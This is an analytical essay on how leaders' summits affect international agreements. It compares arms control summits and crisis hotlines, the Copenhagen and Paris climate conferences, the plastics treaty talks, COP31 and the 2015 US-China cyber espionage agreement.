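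The same study contains good evidence for the opposite view. Nixon at first refused to hold a summit until enough progress had been made to guarantee its success, so the selection problem was the result of deliberate policy. The topics that officials had not prepared also went badly, even though the same leaders were meeting in the same week. In Moscow the two sides mostly repeated their positions on Vietnam and the Middle East and reached no economic agreements. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because Kissinger had deliberately held back the economic talks.

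Wider international relations also affected arms control. By 1972 the Soviet leaders wanted a summit partly because Nixon had opened relations with China, and they received him only two weeks after he had ordered the mining of Haiphong harbour in North Vietnam. *Nixon and Arms Control*, from the University of Virginia Press, recounts that the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968 prevented the first planned SALT talks. The invasion of Afghanistan later ended the chance of ratifying SALT II.

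In these cases, leaders were most useful when officials had reduced a dispute to a few numbers or a single principle. Leaders could then speed up an agreement or improve its terms. A thaw in relations does not explain, for example, why Brezhnev accepted equal numbers on the night he did. How long an agreement lasted depended much more on what happened after the leaders went home. The Senate never voted on the treaty that followed Brezhnev's concession, for reasons that no leader's decision at the summit explains.

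### The hotline and the rules at sea

Two of the most durable arrangements set no limits on weapons. One was a direct communications link. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive. American and Soviet diplomats in Geneva signed an agreement to set up the link in June 1963, without a summit, and it was working by the end of August.

The hotline was a teleprinter, not a telephone. Its cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio link through Tangier as a backup. Each government wrote in its own language, and the other translated. Written messages gave leaders time to think and reduced the risk of mishearing. Operators sent test messages every hour to check that the line worked.

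The American and Soviet governments first used the hotline in a crisis in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, President Lyndon Johnson told Moscow that American aircraft were flying there to investigate. Soviet commanders could otherwise have mistaken the flights for an attack. The governments later added satellite links, fax and email.

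The Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the two countries signed at the 1972 Moscow summit, dealt with a more routine danger. American and Soviet warships followed each other closely and sometimes collided. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with two different Soviet ships in two days. Under the agreement, a ship following another must stay far enough away to avoid a collision. Crews may not aim guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships as if to attack, or shine searchlights at the bridge. Pilots may not fly mock attacks. Ships must signal what they are about to do, and governments must give notice of exercises that could endanger others.

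The navies report incidents to each other through their attachés, which keeps most of them away from politicians. A joint commission reviews the record every year, and these reviews continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Naval officers negotiated almost all of the agreement's text. U.S. State Department historians judged it the most useful and longest-lasting of the "minor" agreements from the summit, and said that both navies found it very useful in practice.

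Bargaining theory helps explain why officials kept using both arrangements. A captain gains almost nothing by ramming another ship, and a government gains little by ignoring a warning. If cheating brings an immediate gain of only 1.2, rather than 3 as in the earlier example, the discount factor needed to keep a deal falls from 2/3 to 0.17 (1 − 1/1.2), so even impatient rivals have reason to cooperate. Frequent use also gave particular people a stake in the arrangements and made failures quick to spot.

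These advantages are not automatic, because a channel is of little use in a crisis if one government refuses to answer as a way of showing displeasure. The United States and China signed an agreement on maritime safety talks in 1998, but China suspended the talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. They resumed in 2024. In February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

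### The Shenzhen declaration

Trump, Xi Jinping and Putin held their first three-way summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum and on the same day as a separate Trump-Xi meeting. Trump's stated goal was denuclearisation, according to *Trump, Putin and Xi end historic nuclear summit with no major deal* (Lotz, 2026). Their declaration, which Xinhua published in full in *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four points. The first three concern reform of the United Nations, fuel supplies and the International Criminal Court. The fourth repeats that nobody can win a nuclear war and promises a dialogue on nuclear risks and the spread of nuclear weapons, but sets no limits or timetable.

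One can judge the result by a standard that someone set in advance. The day before, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump, Xi, and Putin’s nuclear moment* (2026) had advised readers to look for practical next steps rather than a grand bargain. Its suggestions included:

- a promise by all three to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, as the United States and China had affirmed in 2024;
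- regular national reviews of the risk that AI poses to nuclear systems;
- better crisis communications between Washington and Beijing;
- talks on American and Chinese notice of missile tests;
- separate American dialogues with Russia and with China on strategic stability.

The declaration promised none of these specifically, though its general dialogue comes closest to the last. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported that Putin acknowledged the text was not ambitious and said nobody would be forced to comply. Trump rated the meeting 12 on a scale of zero to ten. As bargaining theory predicts, the leaders could celebrate a vague text, so failing on substance had few consequences for them.

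Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, called the 80-minute meeting a missed opportunity in *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). He noted that the same three countries, with Britain and France, had made the same statement about nuclear war in 2022, along with a stronger one about disarmament. The five had also held formal talks on nuclear matters since 2010 without tangible results on arms control.

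Smaller dialogues have done no better. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that the United States and China last met on nuclear arms control in November 2023. China declined to continue, citing American arms transfers to Taiwan. The United States and Russia met three times under Biden before Washington ended their dialogue because Russia invaded Ukraine.

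In one possible sign of movement, Xi's published remarks did not repeat China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it would join arms control talks. The omission is weak evidence of a new policy, and China still has reason to resist equal limits, since its arsenal is much smaller. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* puts China's arsenal at more than 600 warheads, against more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia.

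China's foreign minister said that officials from the three countries would stay in contact. Six days after the summit, Putin's adviser Yuri Ushakov said that the foreign ministries would keep working on the subjects the leaders had discussed, possibly including nuclear risks, according to Life.ru's *Ушаков* (2026).

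## Climate conferences and the US-China climate statements

Climate conferences allow a closer comparison than nuclear summits do. Nearly the same governments met in Copenhagen in 2009 and in Paris in 2015, under the same UN convention and with a deadline they had set themselves. Leaders came to Copenhagen at the end and tried to write the deal, whereas in Paris they gave speeches on the opening day and left the drafting to others. Paris produced a treaty, while Copenhagen produced a three-page text that the conference did not adopt. Leaders should probably come early, as people often conclude from this, but several other things had also changed by 2015.

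Both meetings were conferences of the parties (COPs), the yearly gatherings of the countries that have joined the 1992 UN climate convention. These countries have never agreed on a voting rule, so a COP decides by consensus. This means a few governments can block a text that almost everyone else accepts.

| | Copenhagen, 2009 | Paris, 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | Set in Bali two years earlier | Set in Durban four years earlier |
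| Leaders present | About 115, in the last three days | Over 150, on the opening day |
| State of the text | Nearly 200 pages in June, and still full of disputed wording when the leaders came | 50 pages in the first week |
| Who wrote the final deal | Leaders, ministers and aides from under 30 countries | Delegates and ministers from all countries, with the French hosts combining their proposals |
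| Result | The conference "took note" of it | The conference adopted a treaty |
| Emissions targets | Each country could list its own | Each country must file its own, in five-year cycles |
| Binding duties | None | Filing plans and reporting on progress |

### Leaders as drafters in Copenhagen

According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–19 December 2009* (2009), the June 2009 draft had thousands of square brackets marking disputed wording. Talks also ran on two tracks, one for all countries and one for the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, which set binding targets only for industrialised countries. Developing countries wanted to keep that division, while the United States wanted a single agreement. In *Copenhagen and After*, Khor (2009) wrote that people close to the process knew it could not finish that year.

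The Danish hosts hoped that leaders could overcome this. *The Runaway Summit* (Meilstrup, 2010), which draws on interviews with Danish ministers, negotiators and officials, reports that the prime minister's office had little faith in the UN process and wanted to work out a compromise directly with other leaders. The office's model was the 2002 EU summit, where Denmark had closed the deal on the union's enlargement. Experts warned that the UN was different, with far more varied members and a long history of conflict between rich and poor countries.

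Two months before the Copenhagen conference, Danish Prime Minister Lars Løkke Rasmussen proposed reaching a political agreement there and a legal one later. His climate minister, Connie Hedegaard, feared that this would relieve the pressure on the United States too soon. Bargaining theory supports her concern, since a deadline has less force when leaders can sign something vaguer instead. But Congress had not yet passed a climate law, so Barack Obama may have been unable to sign anything firmer.

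On the second day of the conference, *The Guardian* published a leaked Danish draft. The draft was out of date and contained only half the proposal, which made Denmark seem to be abandoning the Kyoto Protocol. Yvo de Boer, the UN's climate chief, later told his staff that the Danish text had "destroyed two years of effort in one fell swoop." Rasmussen took over the chair from Hedegaard on 16 December, just as the leaders were arriving. Other governments refused to work from his compromise, and the dispute took up a day.

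The following night Rasmussen gathered support for a small group to draft a deal before morning. Accounts differ on who wrote it. The World Bank's *Last Post from Copenhagen* reports that 26 ministers prepared a core document for the leaders. Meilstrup writes that leaders and their aides negotiated overnight, and that 26 leaders drafted the text themselves on Friday.

The Copenhagen talks were stuck mainly on two disputes between the United States and China. The Americans wanted international checks on China's emissions, which Chinese officials saw as a threat to sovereignty. The United States would not agree to cut its own emissions by more than 17 per cent from 2005 levels by 2020. China's premier, Wen Jiabao, was in the city but sent a diplomat to the drafting group. On Friday night Obama walked uninvited into a meeting between Wen and the leaders of India, Brazil and South Africa. These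 five leaders reached the deal, as *Copenhagen and the consequences* also recounts. Obama announced it to the press and flew home, and many delegates learned of it from the internet.

The full conference received the text of the Copenhagen Accord at three in the morning and had an hour to consider it. Venezuela, Bolivia, Sudan, Tuvalu and a few others objected. After a session of nearly 13 hours, the conference took note of the accord but did not adopt it.

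Tørstad (2026), in *How France Delivered COP21*, argues that the root cause of Copenhagen's failure was procedure rather than substance. Governments' negative comments on the summit's procedures outnumbered positive ones by nearly four to one. This is good evidence that governments resented the procedures, but weaker evidence that the procedures caused the failure. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, most countries thought the negotiation was representative enough and wanted to adopt the result. Only a few objected, but under the consensus rule that was enough to block adoption.

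The Accord also had little substance. The leaders could not agree on a year for global emissions to peak or on a figure for long-term cuts. Angela Merkel, the German chancellor, asked why the rich countries could not even state their own targets. A better procedure might have got the Accord adopted, but the text would still have lacked the numbers that governments had refused to give.

The Copenhagen Accord's ideas lasted longer than its reception suggested they would. It promised developing countries $30 billion for 2010 to 2012 and $100 billion a year by 2020, and proposed a new climate fund. During 2010, more than 140 countries expressed support for the Accord, and more than 80 submitted targets or planned actions. That December, the next conference created the Green Climate Fund. Officials later used much of what leaders had failed to conclude, as they had with the warhead limits discussed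 at Reykjavik. The Accord also let each country set its own target, and this practice became the basis of the Paris Agreement.

### What was settled before Paris, and what was not

In 2011 governments set a 2015 deadline for an agreement that would apply to everyone. In 2013 they invited every country to start preparing a national plan. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 29 November* (2015) counts 189 plans, covering 95 per cent of global emissions. Most governments had therefore decided what to offer before the final bargaining began.

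Much else was still unresolved when the leaders spoke on 30 November. An early draft had over 1,700 pairs of brackets. By 5 December there were just under 900, according to *The draft Paris agreement* (2015) by BusinessEurope, a business lobby. Inquirer's *Tracing the twists and turns of COP21 treaty-in-the-making* gives a Reuters count of 939. BusinessEurope saw no compromise yet on any critical issue, including money and the division of duties between rich and poor countries. Yeo (2015) reported in *COP21* that the number of brackets then fell from 367 to 50 in the 24 hours to the evening of 10 December. The conference adopted the treaty two days later.

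This looks like the deadline effect, and it happened more than a week after the leaders' speeches. Governments had settled the form of the deal before Paris, but ministers and delegates settled the division of duties and the money during the second week. The claim that the main bargains were made before Paris is therefore only partly right.

The French hosts had studied Copenhagen and concluded that leaders should give political guidance, not negotiate text. They held short meetings with every delegation, mainly to listen. One representative from a developed country and one from a developing country co-chaired each informal group. New drafts came out each morning, and the French gave some drafting jobs to delegations that had obstructed earlier talks. The French never produced a text of their own, so nobody could reject the agreement as a French imposition.

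It is hard to say how much the leaders' timing contributed to this. Compared with Copenhagen, the negotiators had twice as long, a single track, national plans prepared in advance and hosts who were not fighting among themselves. They also asked for less. Governments can more easily accept a treaty that lets them choose their own targets and sets no penalty for missing them. The leaders might have approved the same text if they had come on the last day.

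Copenhagen is better evidence for the claim than the success in Paris. When leaders took over the Copenhagen talks, experienced negotiators waited in the corridors, much as Nixon left his chief arms negotiator in Helsinki during the 1972 talks in Moscow. Leaders who arrive when a text is nearly finished may do no harm, as the signing of the INF Treaty showed. In Copenhagen, they arrived when the official texts were too long and disputed for anyone to finish in two days.

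### The 2014 announcement in Beijing

The United States and China dealt with part of their Copenhagen quarrel thirteen months before the Paris conference ended. In November 2014, Obama and Xi Jinping announced their next climate targets together in Beijing, where they were attending an Asia-Pacific summit. The United States would cut emissions 26 to 28 per cent below 2005 levels by 2025, according to the White House's *U.S.-China Joint Announcement on Climate Change and Clean Energy Cooperation* (2014). China's carbon dioxide emissions would peak around 2030, when non-fossil sources would supply about 20 per cent of its energy.

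*US-China Jointly Agree to Cut Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (2014), in the trade publication ACHR News, reported that officials had prepared the announcement through months of talks. The meeting therefore has the same selection problem as most successful summits. We cannot tell from the ceremony what, if anything, Obama and Xi settled themselves.

The announcement did influence the later talks, though. Under the 1992 convention, countries had "common but differentiated responsibilities", which in practice meant one set of duties for a fixed list of industrialised countries and another for everyone else. Obama and Xi added that responsibilities should take account of differing national circumstances (IISD, 2014). The UN climate conference in Lima based a compromise on this wording the following month, and the Paris Agreement kept it. The new wording let governments ask more of large developing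 countries without openly abolishing the old division.

Both targets also went further than the two countries' 2009 offers. The United States had offered to cut emissions by 17 per cent between 2005 and 2020, or about 1.1 percentage points a year. Its new target required another 9 to 11 points in five years, or about 2 points a year. China had previously offered only to reduce its emissions relative to the size of its economy, which allows them to keep growing. In 2014 it accepted for the first time that they would peak.

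It is less clear how much China gave up. The White House expected China's emissions to peak before 2030 because of its economic reforms, its plans to reduce air pollution and Xi's energy policy. If so, the promise may have required little beyond what China already planned to do. It could have been shallow, in the terms of Downs and colleagues, and still useful, because other governments could now see that the two largest emitters would both take part.

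The Paris deadline gave this bilateral announcement much of its value. The 2015 date was artificial, but neither Washington nor Beijing could move it alone. The deadline also gave the announcement an immediate use, as the United States promised to file its target with the UN by the end of March 2015. Obama and Xi met again that September and issued a second statement. It set out a shared vision for the Paris agreement, according to the White House's *The United States and China Issue Joint Presidential Statement on Climate Change* (2015). The conference opened nine weeks later.

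Tørstad recommends this order, in which the most powerful governments settle their differences before the larger meeting begins. Leaving such differences to the last evening hurt the Copenhagen conference. Governments had agreed to prepare national plans a year before Obama and Xi spoke, so it would be too much to credit the announcement with the other countries' plans.

### Deadlines that roll over

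Negotiators at Copenhagen missed their deadline, and the conference gave them another year. Negotiators in the UN talks on plastic pollution also missed their deadline and got more time, but those talks have moved more slowly.

Governments began work on a plastics treaty in 2022 and gave themselves two years to finish it (CNA, *Plastic treaty talks chair sees deal possible in March*, 2026). The planned final round, in Busan, South Korea, adjourned without a treaty (PINA, *Plastic pollution treaty negotiations adjourn in Busan, to resume next year*, 2024). Another round collapsed in Geneva in August 2025. Negotiators elected a new chair, Julio Cordano of Chile, in February 2026 and scheduled a meeting in Nairobi for the summer (Jennifer D., *Traité plastique*, 2026).

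On 5 December 2026 KSL's *Plastics treaty chair seeks common ground as countries divided over plastic-production limits* reported that governments were still split on the central dispute, whether the treaty should limit how much plastic countries produce. The heads of delegations will meet in January, and the next full round is due in Nairobi in March 2027. Cordano thinks a deal is possible then, about 27 months late.

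Delay may have weakened the plastics treaty text. SEJ's *One Year On And The Global Plastics Treaty 'Is Going Backwards'* (2026) reports that the chair issued an informal draft in August that campaigners thought diluted key measures. Ocean Conservancy's *A Gut Punch* made a similar complaint about a revised version in December. Campaigners would probably have found a compromise too weak in 2024 as well, so their criticism is poor evidence about the effect of missing the deadline. But judging by the drafts, the chair seems to be seeking agreement by asking for less.

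More time does not always produce a treaty among nearly 200 countries. The Copenhagen and plastics talks originally had two years and the Paris talks had four, but the plastics negotiators have now had four years too and still disagree about what the treaty should cover. Extra time helps when governments need it to work out details or prepare offers at home, but much less when some of them do not want the central provision.

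The latest climate conference, COP31 in Antalya, Turkey, also overran, finishing two days after its planned end on 20 November 2026. That made it the longest COP so far, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). The Turkish and Australian presidency had proposed an overall political text, the "Antalya pact". The European Union, Britain and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected it in the final hours because it had no clear language on curbing fossil fuels.

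Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the EU for insisting on language on fossil fuels and say many developing countries would have accepted the pact despite its flaws. They wrote for the Third World Network, an advocacy group that usually sides with developing countries. European Parliament Research's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026) instead blames a small group that blocked any mention of fossil fuels, and says a majority refused a text without one. Each account favours its own side, but in both the dispute was over whether the text should mention fossil fuels.

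The extra two days produced some agreements. Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock* reports that the presidency counted 36 agenda items on which countries agreed. Carbon Brief describes some of the main ones as fairly limited or procedural. They included a mechanism to help workers and communities as economies move away from fossil fuels, and support for countries hit by climate disasters. Governments did not decide on a proposed target of $120 billion for adapting to climate change.

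The conference's rules limit the consequences of such failures. Under rule 16, any item that governments do not finish automatically goes onto the next year's agenda. In Antalya, this happened to the programme for cutting emissions and to the guidance on what national plans should contain. The rule sensibly prevents one bad week from ending years of work, but it also means a government that dislikes a proposal can usually wait. Bargaining theory predicts this weakness in repeated summits.

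The EU and its allies did at least refuse to sign a text just to have an agreement. Leaders who accept any text that lets them announce success, as in Shenzhen three days earlier, give their opponents little reason to make concessions. A group that will sometimes leave without an agreement may get better offers next time, though the EU and its allies gained nothing by refusing in Antalya.

### How the Paris Agreement has lasted

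The Paris Agreement took effect in November 2016 and has survived so far, and governments still build on it. The Adaptation Fund, which pays for protection against climate damage, began under the Kyoto Protocol, but in Antalya governments arranged for it to serve only the Paris Agreement. However, the United States has withdrawn from the agreement twice, which matters a great deal because the agreement relied on American and Chinese participation. The joint targets of 2014 had a similar weakness, because they depended on later American presidents wanting to meet them.

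Countries can comply with the agreement without meeting their emissions targets, because it obliges them to file plans and report on their progress but not to reach the targets in those plans. A country that promised to cut its emissions by 30 per cent, cut them by 5 per cent and reported this accurately and on time would not have broken the treaty's binding rules on filing and reporting. A government that files its plan late also faces no penalty under the treaty, because the body that oversees compliance can help governments but has no enforcement branch.

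Governments accepted this design's weaker duties in exchange for nearly universal participation. The Kyoto Protocol had set binding targets, but they were modest, averaging about 5 per cent below 1990 levels, and key countries took no part. No single set of targets would have suited 195 countries in 2015.

The agreement's effect is much harder to determine. The plans that governments had filed by the end of the Paris conference put the world on course for about 3°C of warming, while the treaty's goal is well below 2°C. Progress can be measured against that forecast, but a lower forecast in a later year would not show that the treaty caused the improvement. Solar panels and batteries have become much cheaper, and governments also want cleaner air and secure energy supplies. The treaty may have contributed to the lower prices if it persuaded companies to invest. The effect of the 2014 American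 target is hard to isolate for the same reasons.

### Whether repeated review strengthens weak promises

The Paris Agreement was meant to strengthen weak first promises through repetition. Each new plan is supposed to be more ambitious than the last. Halfway through each cycle, governments take stock of their collective progress, and common reporting rules let outsiders see who is falling behind. A government that expects the same scrutiny in five years has some reason to do better.

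The years between Copenhagen and Paris offer some evidence that non-binding pledges can lead to stronger ones. More than 80 countries submitted targets or actions in 2010, none of them legally binding, and by 2015 there were 189 plans. The United States set a steeper target, and China went from pledging to slow the growth of its emissions to promising that they would peak. If negotiators in 2009 had accepted only binding targets, they would probably have got none, and the later plans would have had less to build on.

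However, this happened before the formal review cycle existed, so it shows that pledges can grow from one round to the next, but not that the review makes them grow. The White House emphasized reform and air pollution when it explained China's target, which suggests that the causes were domestic. The number of plans also measures how many governments took part, not how much they committed to do, and a government can file a plan that describes what it already expects to happen.

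Events in Antalya support the sceptics. Eleven years after Paris, governments could not agree on guidance for the plans that the cycle depends on, or on a political text about the main source of emissions. Repeating the cycle gives reluctant governments regular chances to delay as well as reasons to improve. The process also has no penalty, so it relies on embarrassment, which does little to restrain a government that is willing to leave. Hoffman and colleagues' findings on enforcement give more reason for doubt.

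Some countries have made commitments outside the negotiations, without waiting for consensus. In Antalya, around 80 signed up to a global target of meeting 35 per cent of final energy use with electricity by 2035, and growing coalitions backed plans for moving away from fossil fuels. Such groups can promise more than a conference of nearly 200 countries because those who object can stay out, but they also leave out the governments whose emissions would be hardest to cut.

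A fair test of the review cycle would compare similar countries whose plans received different amounts of scrutiny, and check whether those under more scrutiny raised their targets further and then met them. Neither the number of plans filed nor a lower forecast of warming can show whether the reviews had this effect.

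## Cyber agreements made between leaders

Promises about hacking are harder to judge than climate targets, which anyone can compare with published emissions figures. Intruders try to leave no trace, their victims often keep quiet, and a government that catches an intruder may prefer not to reveal how. Of the promises leaders have made about hacking, the one with the most public evidence to judge it by is the agreement that Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced in September 2015.

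### The threat before the visit

Obama had wanted a promise on commercial hacking since he and Xi met in California in June 2013. In April 2015 he signed an executive order that let him impose sanctions on people and companies involved in serious cyberattacks. Two months later, American officials blamed China for a huge theft of records from the Office of Personnel Management, the US government's human resources agency. On 30 August, less than four weeks before Xi was due in Washington, *The Washington Post* reported that the White House was drawing up sanctions against Chinese companies and individuals that had profited from stolen trade secrets. Glaser and Vitello (2016) write in *Xi's First State Visit to US* that the leak was timed to force China to act before Xi arrived.

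Obama's national security adviser, Susan Rice, was in Beijing in late August and apparently warned that the dispute would spoil Xi's visit. Xi then sent an envoy, Meng Jianzhu, who oversaw China's police and courts for the Communist Party. The Diplomat's *US, China Hold Cyber Talks Before Xi's Visit* (2015) dates Meng's trip to 9–12 September. He met the secretary of homeland security, the director of the FBI and Rice, among others. Fortune (2015) relayed reports that an all-night session had ended in "substantial agreement", and that American officials had decided not to let sanctions overshadow the visit. Obama kept up the pressure in public, calling the theft "an act of aggression that has to stop" on 16 September, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*.

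The leaders' envoys had agreed on much of the deal two weeks before the leaders announced it on 25 September. The visit still mattered because it gave Xi something to lose. A state visit to Washington was politically important to him, and a summit date tends to put more pressure on the visitor, as Nixon's arms negotiator noticed in 1972.

The sanctions threat also gave China a reason to keep the promise after making it. Ordinary summit pressure ends once the leaders have signed, but Obama could still impose sanctions after Xi went home, and he said at their joint news conference that he was prepared to.

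### What they promised

According to the White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015), the two governments agreed not to "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" with the aim of giving companies or whole industries a competitive edge. The agreement expressly covered trade secrets and confidential business data.

Under the agreement, both governments could still spy on each other's officials, armed forces and weapons programmes. It covers theft by a private hacker only if a government knowingly supports it, and theft by a government only if it is meant to help a business.

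*U.S. - China Cyber Agreement* (2015), by the American security company CrowdStrike, called this the first time China had recognised a difference between ordinary intelligence work and industrial espionage. Xi didn't have to admit to anything, and days earlier he had told *The Wall Street Journal* that his government did not steal commercial secrets in any form. That denial probably made the promise easier to give, but it also meant there was no agreed starting point, such as the declared stockpile against which the chemical weapons inspectors could measure progress.

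The two governments also agreed to respond promptly to each other's requests for help with malicious activity coming from their territory. They created a ministerial dialogue to review how quickly and how well each side responded. The US attorney general and secretary of homeland security would co-chair it with a Chinese official of similar rank. It would first meet by the end of 2015 and then twice a year. Officials could escalate disputes over the requests through a hotline which, unlike the nuclear hotline, was meant for law enforcement.

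Glaser and Vitello also report a promise not to attack each other's critical infrastructure in peacetime. The White House's list has no such promise, only a statement welcoming a UN expert report on how states should behave online.

### Counting the intrusions

CrowdStrike reported the first apparent breaches of the agreement within a month. According to *China tried to hack U.S. firms even after cyber pact* (Menn, 2015), CrowdStrike's software had blocked hackers linked to the Chinese government at five technology and two pharmaceutical companies, starting on 26 September. Addady (2015) describes a timeline of eleven attempts, the first before Xi had left the United States.

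*CloudStrike's Own Announcement Makes It Clear It Doesn't Have Proof of Ongoing Chinese Economic Cyberattacks* (emptywheel, 2015) countered that attempted break-ins do not prove a breach of the agreement, even if CrowdStrike had identified the hackers correctly. That is right on the agreement's wording, which concerned theft for a commercial purpose. PBS noted that CrowdStrike did not explain its attribution in detail. Three weeks was also very little time for any order from Beijing to reach every hacking team.

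The most thorough public count came the next June in *Redline Drawn* (2016), by FireEye, another American security company. It identified 262 successful break-ins between early 2013 and mid-2016 by 72 groups that FireEye suspected of being based in China or serving Chinese interests. Of those break-ins, 182 hit networks in the United States. FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) reports that the monthly count fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) described the drop as a sign that China appeared to be keeping its word.

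FireEye itself was more careful. Its chart shows activity starting to fall in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. Activity dropped further in the weeks before Xi's visit, and FireEye thought China might have arranged that drop to avoid bad publicity.

The chart counts intrusions active in each month, so a hacker who broke in one January and stayed until June would appear six times. New break-ins may therefore have begun to fall earlier than mid-2014. The chart probably undercounts intrusions in its final months, because victims are slow to notice them. FireEye's investigators at Mandiant put the median delay in 2015 at 146 days, so many intrusions from the spring of 2016 would still have been unknown that June. FireEye also saw mainly intrusions against its own customers.

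Still, FireEye had no obvious reason to invent a decline in Chinese hacking. It sold help to hacked firms, and it soon cut its revenue forecast for the year from at least $780 million to at most $728 million. International Business Times' *Decline in Chinese hacking causes cybersecurity firm FireEye to slash jobs* quotes the company's explanation that individual client jobs had become shorter and smaller.

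CrowdStrike counted failed attempts over three weeks, while FireEye counted successful ones over more than three years, so their findings do not really contradict each other. FireEye also found 13 groups still breaking into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan after the agreement. At one American technology company, hackers packed up data about navigation software, apparently to remove it. Navigation software is useful to both airline suppliers and missile designers, and FireEye said that in such cases it could not tell commercial from military spying without knowing who used the data.

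American officials disagreed with each other too. In November 2015 the counterintelligence chief, Bill Evanina, said he had seen no sign that China's hacking had changed, while unnamed officials told *The Washington Post* that the Chinese military had cut back. In June 2016 a senior official was still not ready to say that China was fully complying, according to NDTV's *Chinese Economic Cyber Espionage Plummets in the US*.

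### Why the numbers fell

The Council on Foreign Relations asked whether the September 2015 agreement was a real breakthrough or a tactical move to avoid sanctions and save the summit. Neither the agreement nor the sanctions threat, which became public in August 2015, can have started a fall that began in mid-2014. They could only have kept it going or made it steeper.

An earlier American measure fits the timing of the decline better. In May 2014 the Justice Department indicted five officers of the People's Liberation Army for commercial hacking, the first such charges against a foreign government's personnel. Intrusions began to fall within weeks. FireEye suspected that Beijing had taken the indictment more seriously than the many Americans who dismissed it as a gesture because China would never hand the officers over. Public exposure alone looks like a weaker explanation, because Mandiant,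 a security company that FireEye later bought, had published a detailed account of one army hacking unit in February 2013, and intrusions stayed high for another year.

Xi's domestic reforms are the main rival explanation. His anti-corruption campaign, which began in late 2012, targeted officials who used state resources for their own purposes, who could have included military hackers stealing for companies on the side. In February 2014 he took charge of a new internet security body. The reorganisation that put the army's hackers under one command came only on 31 December 2015, too late to explain the start of the fall but early enough to affect its last months. If these reforms were the cause, China's promise to Obama required little of it, as Downs and colleagues would expect of an agreement with no enforcement clause.

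The hackers may also have become better at hiding. FireEye found no coordinated change in methods. One group used the same tools against chemical companies from mid-2014 to June 2016, while another replaced some of its tools after a report exposed them. This is some evidence against a general move into hiding, but FireEye could only describe the groups it detected. Some of the activity also moved elsewhere, with one group switching from American organisations to targets in Taiwan, India and Japan while using servers in the United States as a base.

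Comparing countries would help to separate these causes. If the agreement mattered, hacking of American companies should have fallen faster after September 2015 than hacking of companies in countries without such a deal, but FireEye's monthly chart combines the two groups. Even with separate figures, the comparison would only have worked until November, when the G20 leaders, including Xi and Obama, said that no country should steal intellectual property online for commercial advantage.

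Kevin Mandia, who ran FireEye, thought several causes had contributed, including the threat of sanctions. That seems the safest interpretation, since American pressure and Chinese reforms were both under way before the summit. The agreement let Xi present a retreat as a principle both countries had agreed on.

### How the agreement faded

The ministerial dialogue began well. It met in December 2015, June 2016 and December 2016, as the leaders had promised. At the first meeting officials agreed on guidelines for requesting help and procedures for the hotline. China sent senior people to the second even though the American secretary of homeland security had pulled out after a mass shooting in Orlando.

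In 2017, Donald Trump and Xi replaced the 2015 process with a broader dialogue on law enforcement and cybersecurity. It met only once, in October 2017, and reaffirmed the 2015 promise. The talks lasted about two years in all, although neither government renounced the promise.

In March 2018 the US Trade Representative concluded that China was still hacking American companies to steal their secrets, and used the finding to help justify tariffs. Yet Mitchell (2018) reported in *State Dept. 'monitoring China's adherence' to '15 agreement on espionage* that in July the State Department would say only that it was "monitoring" China's commitment. Neither was a neutral judge, because the trade office was building a case for penalties and the diplomats wanted to keep talking. The tariffs also changed China's incentives, since they were imposed over a long list of complaints and keeping this one promise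 would not have lifted them.

The Justice Department's indictments are better evidence because they give names and dates, though courts have tested few of the charges. In October 2018 prosecutors accused Chinese intelligence officers of stealing designs for a jet engine, but most of what they described had happened by May 2015, before the agreement. In a more relevant indictment, from November 2017, they charged three men at a Guangzhou security firm with taking files on a satellite navigation product from the American company Trimble between December 2015 and March 2016. They did not allege that the Chinese government was behind the men, and without that link the alleged theft would not breach the agreement.

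The clearest accusation came in December 2018, when American prosecutors charged two men who they said had worked with China's Ministry of State Security. The men's group had broken into companies that manage other firms' computer systems, and through them reached clients in at least a dozen countries. This time the American government said openly that China had violated its 2015 commitment. The people charged in 2014 were army officers, whereas those charged by 2018 were civilian intelligence officers and contractors, whose links to the state are harder to prove. Part of the fall that FireEye recorded may therefore reflect the army's withdrawal from this work before others took it over.

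### Two agreements with Russia

Obama and Vladimir Putin had made a different kind of cyber agreement in June 2013. They announced it on the margins of a G8 summit in Northern Ireland, SecurityWeek reported, after two years of talks between officials. Neither promised to stop doing anything. The White House's *FACT SHEET* on the agreement sets out three links:

- the two countries' computer emergency teams would exchange technical data on malicious software that seemed to come from each other's territory;
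- either government could send formal questions about an incident through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which have had staff on duty around the clock since the late 1980s;
- the White House cybersecurity coordinator and a deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council would have a secure telephone line.

A new U.S.-Russia working group was supposed to start within a month. It first met on 21–22 November 2013, according to the White House's *Joint Statement on the Inaugural Meeting of the U.S.-Russia Bilateral Presidential Commission*. Four months later Russia annexed Crimea, and the United States suspended the group's parent commission.

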